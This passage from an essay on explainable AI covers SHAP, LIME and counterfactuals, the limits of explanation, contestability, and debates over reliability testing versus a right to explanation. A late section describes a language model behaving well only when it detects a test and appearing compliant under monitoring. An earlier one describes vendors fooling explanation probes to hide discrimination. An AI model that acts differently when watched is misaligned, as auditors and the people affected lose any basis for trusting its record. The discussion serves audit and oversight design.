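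Even when calculated exactly, SHAP's shares don't show which part of a score comes from features acting together. In the bank's model, income alone adds 0.3 and the debt record alone adds 0.2, which would bring the score to 0.7. The remaining 0.2 arises only when the two occur together, and SHAP splits it evenly between them. A second model could score the same applicant 0.2 with neither feature, 0.6 with her income alone, 0.5 with her debt record alone and 0.9 with both. It has no combined effect, but its shares are also 0.4 and 0.3. With her income and other people's debt records, she would average 0.5 under the first model and 0.6 under the second. The shares don't show this difference, which could matter a lot to her if the bank refuses anyone above 0.55.

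### Naming the smallest change

A refused applicant may care more about what to do next than about how the model works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling applicants what would have changed the result. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it with £45,000. They think such explanations can help people understand a decision, contest it and get a different one next time. This does not require the bank to disclose its model or the applicant to understand it.

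A computer can find the statement by holding the model fixed and adjusting the applicant's data to make this total small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The applicant's real data are x, the altered data are x′, and y′ is the score he needed. The first term penalizes missing that score, and the program raises λ until the result is close enough. The second term, d, divides each change by how much that input typically varies from person to person, then adds up the results. Without this division, £1,000 of income would count a thousand times as much as one year of age. Measuring distance this way also tends to favor changing only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

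Wachter and colleagues tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Even this network had 941 weights. They looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would produce an average predicted grade. Some early answers were nonsense, such as a value of 0.3 for a race variable that could only be 0 or 1. Once they allowed only 0 or 1, the answers for Black students included changing their race to white. This showed, without any examination of the weights, that the network's predictions depended on race. The researchers warn that an answer that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

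Joan Pruitt's counted income was $80 over the limit for heating help, so the smallest change that would have qualified her might be earning $80 less. That is true but bad advice. She would learn much more from being told that she would have qualified if her brother's transfers had been loans. A program can find that answer only if a developer has made "loan or support" one of its inputs. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, since the nearest one may concern something they cannot change, but someone still has to decide which ones to send.

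### What a simpler model must leave out

Rudin objects to explaining complex models after the fact at all. She argues that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the person reading it cannot tell whether their case is one of them.

She also points out that a second model can make the same predictions for different reasons. ProPublica's journalists fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race still mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and the real formula does not seem to be a simple sum. She would call such models "summaries of predictions". The term also fits the weighted sum in the court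 example, which matches the network's decisions about whom to hold but gets the effect of youth wrong.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a formal version of the first objection. He measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs. An explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some input, because otherwise the explanation's program would give the same outputs as the model and be shorter than the shortest program that does. This doesn't show that the two differ anywhere near the applicant, and Rao also proves that an explanation limited to one region can be much simpler than the model and still accurate there. Defenders of LIME can accept both results, because they claim only that it describes the model locally.

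A second theorem does apply to local descriptions. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation of one decision informative only if the set of models that could have produced it is less complex than the set the recipient started with. Suppose a score rises steadily with income overall but has tiny ripples. The slope at £30,000 depends on the ripple there and doesn't help predict the score at £31,000. Günther and colleagues prove that slopes and counterfactuals are uninformative when the recipient knows only that the model is smooth in the mathematical sense, which allows for ripples. They also prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth.

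The same work shows that SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow, and slopes do if the vendor can guarantee that the score never changes abruptly. A vendor could also guarantee that an explanation holds for everyone within a certain distance of the applicant. In each case the vendor has to reveal something about the model beyond the explanation. But an explanation can be useful without meeting Günther and colleagues' demanding standard. The applicant who hears about the £45,000 has learned one true fact about the model. That may be all he needs if he is about to get a raise to that figure, though he still can't assume that £46,000 would be enough.

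Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for neural networks and other moderately flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at how the model will behave when an input changes. The two loan models with identical shares are a small example of this. The researchers found that running the model again with different inputs can give better answers.

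Language models are far more complicated than any of these examples. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that if an AI system performs well in a complex environment, no short explanation can be faithful to everything it does. They advise explaining only the parts of its behavior that matter for the task, and writing rules on the assumption that explanations will be incomplete.

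### When explanations disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same decision and get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had run into this problem. One had seen a bankruptcy count toward refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know what to do.

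In a test on loan data reported in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important inputs but ordered them differently. LIME ranked owning a home first, and SHAP ranked it eleventh. A bank that gives applicants a single main reason could therefore change that reason by switching from one method to the other.

The same method can also give different explanations for the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant, Alice, whom a model confidently refuses a loan. On one run, SHAP lists the size of the loan, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the main reasons. On a second run with the same model and data, it lists her savings, her checking account and her credit history. The reasons differ because SHAP replaces some of her details with values from a random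 sample of other people's records, and the sample changed between runs. The researchers found such instability across several datasets and types of model, using samples of 100 records, the size that SHAP's own tutorials commonly use. Larger samples give steadier results but take more computation, and even at 100 records, explaining 9,000 decisions took about a day on one powerful processor. In the tests reported in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for the same case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

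Better software could reduce this kind of noise, but it would not remove the disagreements that come from the models themselves. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) used 24 datasets to make 93,510 comparisons between models that gave identical predictions. In 35.4% of the comparisons, SHAP ranked the inputs very differently for the two models. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while models of different types, such as decision trees and weighted sums, often did not. In his example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but one explanation gives his prior convictions as the main reason and the other gives his age. Both explanations may be correct, just as the formula and the network in the court example hold the same people using different calculations, but the reason the defendant hears then depends on which product the county bought.

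Correlated inputs make this worse. If income and rent rise and fall together, a model may rely mainly on income, while a retrained copy may rely mainly on rent and predict just as well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof that in such cases no complete ranking of the inputs can be both faithful to the model and stable when developers retrain it.

When explanations disagree, companies can also choose which one to give. Bordt and Raidl (2022) argue that whoever provides an explanation usually has interests opposed to those of the person receiving it, and may manipulate the explanation. Alice's bank could run SHAP twice and send her whichever list is less likely to bring a complaint, without falsifying anything.

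LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial records, many of which describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. A dishonest vendor could write a program that detects these records and gives them harmless answers, while it discriminates against real applicants. Krishna and colleagues cite experiments showing that both methods are vulnerable to deception. An auditor who only reads the explanations would be unlikely to notice, so he would need to run the system himself on realistic cases.

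### Showing that a decision was wrong

Suppose Alice gets a faithful explanation, and it includes something that looks absurd, such as that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that this isn't sufficient grounds for overturning the refusal. They examine counterfactuals, LIME and anchors, a related method that finds a set of facts that is nearly always sufficient for the model's decision. They prove that even if Alice's intuition is right, its conflict with the explanation shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case.

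A counterfactual may show that the bank, which refused Alice, would accept an almost identical applicant. If the two ought to get the same answer, the bank has made a mistake about one of them, but the mistake may be accepting the other applicant. Sometimes neither decision is a mistake, as when a lender refuses an applicant of 17 and accepts one of 18 because only the older one can legally sign. Almost every model makes errors somewhere, so finding one in a similar case is weak evidence about Alice's own refusal.

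Freiesleben and colleagues identify three things that would, by the bank's own standards, justify reversing its decision. The simplest is false data, if correcting it would change the result. Another is evidence the model never considered. A student accused of cheating, for example, can show her handwritten notes and earlier drafts, and a professor would take them into account even if a detection program could not.

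The remaining argument is based on the fact that many models predict almost equally well. Suppose a bank could have trained ten such models by the same process, and four of them would have accepted Alice. If her data are correct and the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used, the chance that her refusal was a mistake is at least 40%. This is because either the six models that refuse her or the four that accept her are wrong, and the bank chose among them arbitrarily.

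To use any of these grounds, people need information that LIME and SHAP don't provide. Freiesleben and colleagues would show them the data on file, tell them how far equally good models disagree about their case, and let them run the model with other inputs. Glenn Rodríguez could have used the last option to test question 19 himself in a minute. Similarly, Pruitt's agency could add a note to her file that the transfers were loans and run the agent again. It should run the agent several times with the note and several times without it, because a language model may give different answers to the same input.

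Counterfactuals can still help when the data are wrong. An applicant who reads that the bank refused him because he earns £30,000, when he earns £46,000, has found the error and can prove it. Wachter and colleagues were right that such explanations can support a challenge, but here the applicant relies more on the income the bank has on file than on the hypothetical income that would have changed its decision. Such a challenge also leaves the bank's aims and its tolerance for mistakes unquestioned, so someone who thinks the cut-off itself is unfair needs a different argument.

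### What explanations do for the people who receive them

Explaining a model after the fact has produced the best results with people who are checking the model, rather than people affected by its decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad program to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two mistakes: a husky on snow labeled a wolf, and a wolf without snow labeled a husky. At first, ten students trusted the program and twelve suspected that it was using the snow. After they saw which parts of each picture had influenced the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change. All the students had also studied machine learning, and the fault was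 easy to see once pointed out.

In another of their tests, crowd workers improved the program that sorted messages about religion. The workers saw which words it relied on and struck out the ones that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds took less than eleven minutes in total and made the program much more accurate on the fresh web pages. Explanations seem useful for finding faults when a person already knows what a sensible reason would look like.

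Doctors may be in that position too. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (2024) describes a radiologist who would probably trust a diagnosis of cancer if the explanation pointed to tissue she considered cancerous. If it pointed to something irrelevant, she might dismiss the model. These judgments are reasonable only if the explanation is faithful. If it isn't, she may reject a good model, or accept a bad one because a faulty explanation happened to mark the right spot. Rudin gives an example of how little such a picture can reveal. In one photograph of a dog, the areas highlighted to explain why it might show a Siberian husky were almost the same as those highlighted to explain why it might show a flute.

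Understanding a model can also make people less careful. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who found that people could become worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes when the model was supposed to be easy to interpret. This is a warning for Rudin's side as well, because a caseworker who can follow every step of a calculation may stop asking whether the result makes sense. Another study that Krishna and colleagues cite found that even many data scientists did not understand the leading explanation methods well and could not use them effectively to find faults.

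People affected by a decision are in a weaker position, since they usually see only their own case. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment with 859 British adults, which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin reported in November 2026. Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group was told how the AI worked in general, another was told how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60.

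The explanations also made people less willing to appeal. Their intention to appeal was 5.26 out of seven without an explanation, 4.46 with the general one and 4.33 with the one about their own case. The researchers attribute most of the rise in trust to people feeling that the court had treated them with respect. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, argues that explanations signal that the court takes people's concerns seriously.

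This result is also worrying. A general account of how an AI works reduced people's wish to appeal nearly as much as an account of the particular ruling did, even though the general account contains nothing about whether that ruling is right. The reported comparison was between people who got different explanations, not between correct and mistaken rulings. Trust fell in the wolf experiment because the explanation revealed a fault, but here it rose without any sign that people had become better at judging the decision.

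Appeals are one way courts find their mistakes. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavorable rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and half of the losing parties appeal, whether the ruling was right or wrong. A higher court then reviews 50 of the wrong rulings. If explanations reduce the appeal rate to 40% for right and wrong rulings alike, it reviews only 40. The higher court hears 100 fewer appeals, but ten people who should have won lose their chance to have the error corrected. Most of them would never know the ruling was wrong, and they might well report that the process had been fair.

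Respectful treatment still has value, and hopeless appeals waste people's time and money. But more trust is a clear benefit only if it grows mainly among people who received correct rulings, while those who received wrong ones become more likely to object. A court could test this by giving explanations to a random half of the parties and comparing how many wrong rulings are overturned in each half.

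## The case for judging systems by tested results

A court that ran such a trial of its explanations would be judging them by their results. Some philosophers would judge the whole system the same way, and hold that a hospital or agency may rely on a system that has done well in good tests even if no one can see how it works.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London bases this argument on medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium as a mood stabilizer for decades, though its mechanism is still uncertain. They also adjust treatments for age, sex and other illnesses in ways that no trial has covered, often without being able to say exactly what they relied on. London concludes that opacity alone can't disqualify a machine, since opaque judgments are an ordinary part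 of medical care.

He adds that plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were developing cancer and dying more often than the comparison group.

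London's claim depends on how well the causes are understood. A structural engineer understands loads and materials well enough to explain why a bridge will stand, so people can reasonably ask her to. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, as in much of medicine, he thinks testing matters more than explanation, and that preferring a simpler but less accurate model could lead to more deaths. He wants regulators to approve a system only for a named task, much as they approve a drug for a named condition. Developers would test it on data from varied settings, look for the conditions in which it fails, compare it with current care in forward-looking trials, and keep auditing it once it is in use.

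One much-discussed case challenges this view. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than others, because hospitals were sending them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and correct. London answers that the network was right about who dies under normal care, and would mislead only a hospital that used it for something else, such as deciding who needs intensive care. That is true, but an accuracy test on the hospital's old records would not have exposed the danger. A doctor who could read the asthma weight might have noticed the problem before any patient was harmed.

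Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found a related fault in a program that used predicted medical spending to decide which patients got extra care. The program predicted spending accurately and would have passed a test of those predictions, but it underestimated Black patients' needs because they were sicker than white patients with the same predicted spending.

### Trusting a process from the outside

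The philosopher Juan Durán bases this view on reliabilism, the theory that a person has good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. She can trust her eyesight, for example, without knowing how the retina works. Durán and Jongsma apply this idea to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021).

The argument starts from the premise that nobody can follow the steps of a large trained model, because human memory is too small and human calculation too slow. On this view, an explanation program can't remove the difficulty, because a doctor looking at a heatmap still needs a reason to believe that it shows what the model did, and the program that drew it may be just as opaque. But doctors can get evidence of a system's reliability from outside it. If that evidence is good, they have grounds to believe the system's next answer, such as a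 recommended dose of chemotherapy.

Durán and Nico Formanek, who first developed the theory for computer simulations, express its central claim as a comparison of probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy, given a reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy, given an unreliable system that has been lucky so far)

A reliable system and an unreliable one may both have been right ten times out of ten, but only the reliable one gives good grounds for trusting its eleventh answer. A user therefore needs more than the score to tell them apart. Durán and Formanek propose four kinds of evidence. Developers can compare the program's answers with known solutions and experimental data, and check whether a result is merely a product of the model's simplifications. They can also draw on the history of successful and failed systems, and on the judgment of experts.

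*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning across the sciences. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarizes a later version of Durán's list, which includes the social processes through which communities come to accept a system. Acceptance alone is weak evidence. For example, the judge who sentenced Eric Loomis accepted his COMPAS scores, but that was no reason to think the scores were right.

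The premise about explanation programs counts against LIME and SHAP, but not against a four-line rule list, which needs no second program to explain it. Durán and Jongsma ask whether insisting on readable models would defeat the purpose of using AI. The answer depends on how much less accurate such models are.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that a reliable answer doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a system correctly warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups put safety first, and the prediction doesn't show which group is right. A review of the medical debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, similarly finds a compelling case against black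 boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

*AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) compares opaque systems to human specialists. A patient would need something like medical training to follow her doctor's reasoning fully, yet it is reasonable for her to defer to him. Ross thinks people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust, so other evidence of trustworthiness might be enough. The comparison is imperfect because another doctor can follow and correct the first one's reasoning, but no profession can yet do this for a large neural network.

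### The double-standard argument

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people do not meet. Officials can give reasons for refusing a loan or granting parole, but those reasons do not reveal the mental processes that produced the decision. A credit officer may prefer a well-dressed applicant to an unshaven one, and then find a respectable reason for refusing the second. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reconstructs the argument with two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, the demand that it be more transparent is mistaken.

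Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanations, but they object to rules that demand an account of how a system works internally. Someone who spends months deciding whether to change careers will usually explain the choice in a few sentences, naming the factor that mattered most. They think official decisions have the same structure, and that explanations of automated decisions should too. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we explain a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and aims. For instance, someone might say that a chess program moved its queen because it "wanted" to protect its king.

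People may ask less of human decision-makers because they overestimate how well they understand them. Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues favor this explanation.

### How well people know their own reasons

A 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson provides the classic evidence that people misreport their reasons. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

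In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues published an experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had.

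These experiments show that people can give false reasons without noticing, but not how often judges or doctors do so. The stockings were identical, so no shopper had a good reason to give, whereas a judge hears arguments from both sides and has to answer them. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, also points out that the participants in the photograph experiment never explained their original choices, so nobody knows whether those explanations would have been accurate.

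### Reasons to ask more of machines

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had given the plane's automatic stability system the wrong angle, and the system pushed the nose down. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) uses the crash to show what an explanation from the intentional stance leaves out. It is accurate to say that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it, but investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

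Günther and Kasirzadeh accept a double standard, at least as a default. Engineers can examine an algorithm's design more easily than anyone can examine a brain, and they can change it, so they bear more responsibility. The default could be set aside if it would keep a very useful system out of service. Their example of the 737 supports disclosing sensors, data and overall design more clearly than it supports requiring engineers to understand every weight. The 737's fault lay in a choice that engineers had made and could describe, but a trained network may contain no such choice.

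Hill is willing to grant that people are as opaque as machines, but he argues that human opacity is less dangerous because human minds evolved slowly, in similar surroundings, and go wrong in familiar ways. AI systems, he says, change quickly and learn from very different data, so they may discriminate in ways that are new and harder to detect. His extreme example is a machine that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human official would do. Hill probably overstates how uniform people are, since officials handle similar files differently, which is why the "benefits roulette" exists. But one official's odd habit affects only her own cases, while Michigan's fraud model repeated its mistakes across thousands.

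Peters makes a different objection, drawing on the same line of psychological research, which also suggests that defending a choice can affect what people later choose and believe. In a follow-up to the photograph experiment, people who had defended a face they had not originally chosen tended to choose it when they saw the pair again. In another experiment, people rated a political statement and then received false feedback that they had endorsed the opposite view. Many did not notice and gave reasons for the view they had not held. Their attitudes shifted toward that view, and the shift was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

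Peters concludes that giving a reason is partly a commitment. If a recruiter says she rejected someone for lack of experience, colleagues will criticize her for hiring an equally inexperienced candidate the next day, so she has a motive to make experience count from then on, even if it was not the real cause the first time. LIME has no such effect on the model it is used to explain. If its output attributes a decision to a prisoner's age when the model actually used his ethnicity, the model will go on using ethnicity until a programmer finds the error.

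This difference is real, but it does little to help the applicant the recruiter has already rejected, and it depends on somebody comparing the recruiter's decisions. Peters takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as evidence that people live up to their stated reasons, but complaints may also be rare because few people check. A language-model agent complicates the contrast because it reads its own earlier text as it works. The sentence about "regular support" in Joan Pruitt's log could have influenced the later steps in her case, but it would not affect the next claimant's case unless a developer stored it.

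### Justifying a decision without tracing it

The philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu argued in 2026 that people who ask for transparent systems really need justifiable ones. A transparent system shows how it reached a decision, while a justifiable one helps people understand why the decision is correct. They imagine an opaque model that makes recommendations and a second model, trained in the relevant subject and in moral philosophy, that generates arguments for those recommendations. The arguments need not describe what the first model did.

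In their example, Dave has late-stage cancer, and his doctor, Susan, leans toward chemotherapy. It might give him a few more years but would ruin his enjoyment of food, which is central to his culture and his life with his community. The system recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity. Telling Dave about the role of ethnicity would be transparent but would give him no reason to agree. He would have a reason if he were told that chemotherapy would take away something he values more than extra time, and that explanation would also show Susan what she had overlooked.

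Muralidharan and Savulescu also use this idea to argue against relying on track records alone. Suppose one system is right 99% of the time but gives no reasons, while another is right 80% of the time and gives reasons. If they disagree about a patient and the second produces decisive evidence, the doctor should follow the second. The first system is still wrong in one case out of a hundred, and the evidence may show that this is one of those cases.

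But a fluent program can also produce arguments for a bad decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu discuss Sam, a Black applicant whom a bank refuses because his credit score of 680 is below 720. That threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, but it refuses white applicants only if they score below 660. Each refusal comes with a respectable justification, and the discrimination appears only when somebody compares many decisions. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that the bank should audit its decisions for consistency, and that it would still need to do so even if someone could read the model. That seems right, but it means that justifications can't protect Sam without a check on the system's results.

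In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) proposes judging language models in moral roles by their conduct. He assumes they have no moral understanding and asks only whether they reliably behave as a human moral agent would. His ten criteria are moral concordance (acting in line with widely accepted principles), context sensitivity, normative integrity (keeping to a set of values), metaethical awareness, system resilience, trustworthiness, corrigibility (accepting correction), partial transparency, functional autonomy and moral imagination. Under this approach, a reason a model invents after acting can be acceptable if it justifies the action by standards that people can assess.

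Brophy illustrates the criteria with a self-driving public bus and reports that ChatGPT-4o reasoned well about the bus's dilemmas. That is evidence of what the model writes about a dilemma described to it, which may differ from what it would do if it were driving. He concedes that several of his criteria are hard to measure in real settings. Moral concordance also requires people to agree on the right answer, and on many moral questions they don't.

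### Soldiers who cannot see inside a weapon

A deployer can also test and train the people who use the system. Wood and Rebera argue that soldiers can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good character, trained intuition, practical judgment and a basic knowledge of what the system can do. A targeting system may correctly identify enemy soldiers who are lawful targets but miss something that makes attacking them wrong. Wood and Rebera hold that no developer can train a system on every factor that might matter in a decision to kill, and that no rulebook could replace a person who sees what the situation requires.

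They also acknowledge that putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee control, since she may defer to the machine or have no time to intervene. They describe judgment as a finite resource. If so, an officer who has approved forty targets in a row may have little judgment left for one she should reject.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests that soldiers should begin by treating such systems somewhat like working dogs. A handler can't inspect a dog's reasoning, but she learns what it does well and badly, and she is responsible for how she uses it. Wood also warns that reliability is only one part of trust. A weapon might find and hit enemy vehicles every time, regardless of any civilians beside them. One that holds fire when civilians are near would hit fewer vehicles but might be more ethical.

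The comparison with dogs works less well when a vendor updates the system, because the handler may then be working with one that behaves differently. An army also needs evidence that training improves officers' judgment. Wood and Rebera stress that many good human traits can't be quantified, but an army could plant known errors in exercises and compare how many of the errors trained and untrained officers catch.

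### Where a good record is weak evidence

Rare cases are a problem even for an honest and careful test. Suppose Pruitt's agency tests its agent on 10,000 old claims, and 20 of them, or one in 500, depend on a family loan. The agent could get all 20 wrong and still score 99.8% if it made no other mistakes. If it got all 20 right, the agency could be 95% confident only that the agent's error rate on such claims was below about 14%. To get that figure below 1%, the agency would need about 300 loan claims without a mistake, which would mean testing about 150,000 randomly chosen claims. It could search its files for loans instead, but only if somebody had already thought of loans as a possible weakness. A reviewer might get that idea from a log showing that the agent never found the paragraph about a loan.

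A system that did well in one place may also do worse in another. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Reliability can differ even if the system itself works exactly as before. For example, a test might catch 90% of people with a disease and wrongly flag 5% of those without it. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, it flags 180 of them and 40 healthy people, so 82% of its warnings are right. In a general practice where only 20 of every 1,000 are ill, it flags 18 of them and 49 healthy people. Only 27% of its warnings are right there, so a doctor who relied on the clinic's figure would frighten many healthy patients.

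London requires tests in varied settings and continued audits, which cover much of this. These requirements are harder to meet when a vendor keeps changing the model, because every major update needs new tests. The British asylum summaries show why early results need checking. They did worse in a later check than in the pilot, although the two may have been marked differently.

A system that behaves differently when it detects a test is a more serious problem. In 2015 American regulators accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a language model could develop similar behavior without anyone intending it if its training rewarded good behavior mainly in situations that looked like tests. Brophy cites research suggesting that monitoring can teach a model to appear compliant.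 He uses this to argue against putting a rule-based program in charge of a language model, but it also counts against any criteria that rely on observed conduct.

Durán's inequality helps a user here only if the next results come from the same process as the tested ones. If the system can tell a test from a real case, ten thousand more tests of the same kind will add very little. Auditors can get around this by choosing real decisions at random after the system has made them, as federal and state teams already do with unemployment claims, so that the system can't predict which cases they will check. This works well when mistakes are common enough to turn up in a sample and the agency can correct them. An agency that finds its error can still pay Pruitt's heating bill, but an army can't undo a strike, so before trusting a system with that decision, it would have good reason to want evidence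 from inside the model too, if researchers can provide any.

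## The case that people are owed reasons

Suppose researchers could provide that evidence, and it showed that a system almost never made mistakes. Some philosophers and lawyers hold that the system could still wrong the people it makes decisions about, because institutions owe people reasons as well as correct answers.

### Planning ahead and correcting mistakes

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody who could explain why. Sarah Bax, who taught math there, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it couldn't explain. In *The Right to Explanation* (2021), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people in this position have a moral right to an explanation.

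Vredenburgh argues that because a right limits what decision-makers may do, it must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat. It must also protect that interest better than the alternatives would, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject. The interest in this case is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to speak up for oneself with knowledge of the rules. People use it to influence the rules, plan around them and get mistakes corrected. She thinks it matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them, such as courts and welfare agencies.

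People may need reasons to recognize that something has gone wrong, though a critic could reply that they only need evidence of it. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint with the federal employment commission based on that one word. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh points out that most applicants would not see anything to complain about in a "red" score unless the employer told them why it thought the test was relevant to the job.

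The harder problem for Vredenburgh is how to give everyone a useful explanation at a reasonable cost. A simple explanation may leave out what the person needs, a detailed one may be impossible to understand without an expert, and writing a personal one for everybody would be very expensive. She answers that institutions owe people a high-level description of the rules, the main reasons for them, and general information about how to meet the rules. Experts would help those who need it, free of charge.

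An Australian program for detecting welfare overpayments, which she discusses, suggests how useful a high-level description can be. The program spread each person's yearly income evenly across the year. A woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits. The program would count her income as A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing, and calculate that she owed money. The woman could spot the mistake from a single sentence about averaging, without seeing any code.

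That works because somebody wrote the averaging rule. For a complex trained model, Vredenburgh suggests still using the model to make the decisions but explaining them with a simpler set of rules. The right she defends then depends on methods like those discussed earlier, which can give a person the wrong reasons.

Bram Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, reaches a similar conclusion from fewer premises. He says that explaining an outcome means naming its causes, and that someone who knows the causes knows what to change to get a different outcome. People need this knowledge about life-changing decisions to shape their lives according to their own goals. An opaque system leaves them without it, and so undermines their autonomy.

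Vaassen imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects candidates for every government job. It chooses better than any team of people or any rival program. It is also fair, the public trusts it, and rejected applicants can ask a person to reconsider. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who hopes for a government career can't tell whether to take an extra math course or keep her role in the student union. She also can't judge how much time with friends and family is worth giving up for that career. If she fails, it seems unfair to hold her responsible for not having prepared.

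This argument requires less than a full account of the model. Vaassen thinks people should know the patterns that hold across most cases, such as that applicants without a degree almost never succeed, but don't need to know that a Twitter handle with no numerals slightly helps one small group. The argument applies equally to a secretive human committee, so it avoids the double standard that Zerilli and colleagues criticize.

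If people are owed reasons so that they can act on them, the reasons should come early. A letter explaining a refusal arrives after the student has chosen her courses. Some people can't act on an explanation at all. A patient who is too old or too ill to qualify for a transplant can't use the explanation to change the outcome, so his claim to one needs some other basis.

### What the decision-maker owes

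In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that people who make high-stakes decisions about others owe them duties of consideration, which govern both how decision-makers form beliefs about a person and how they act. They argue that relying on an opaque system sometimes violates those duties, and that such a violation is a weighty reason against using the system. This leaves open that other reasons could outweigh it.

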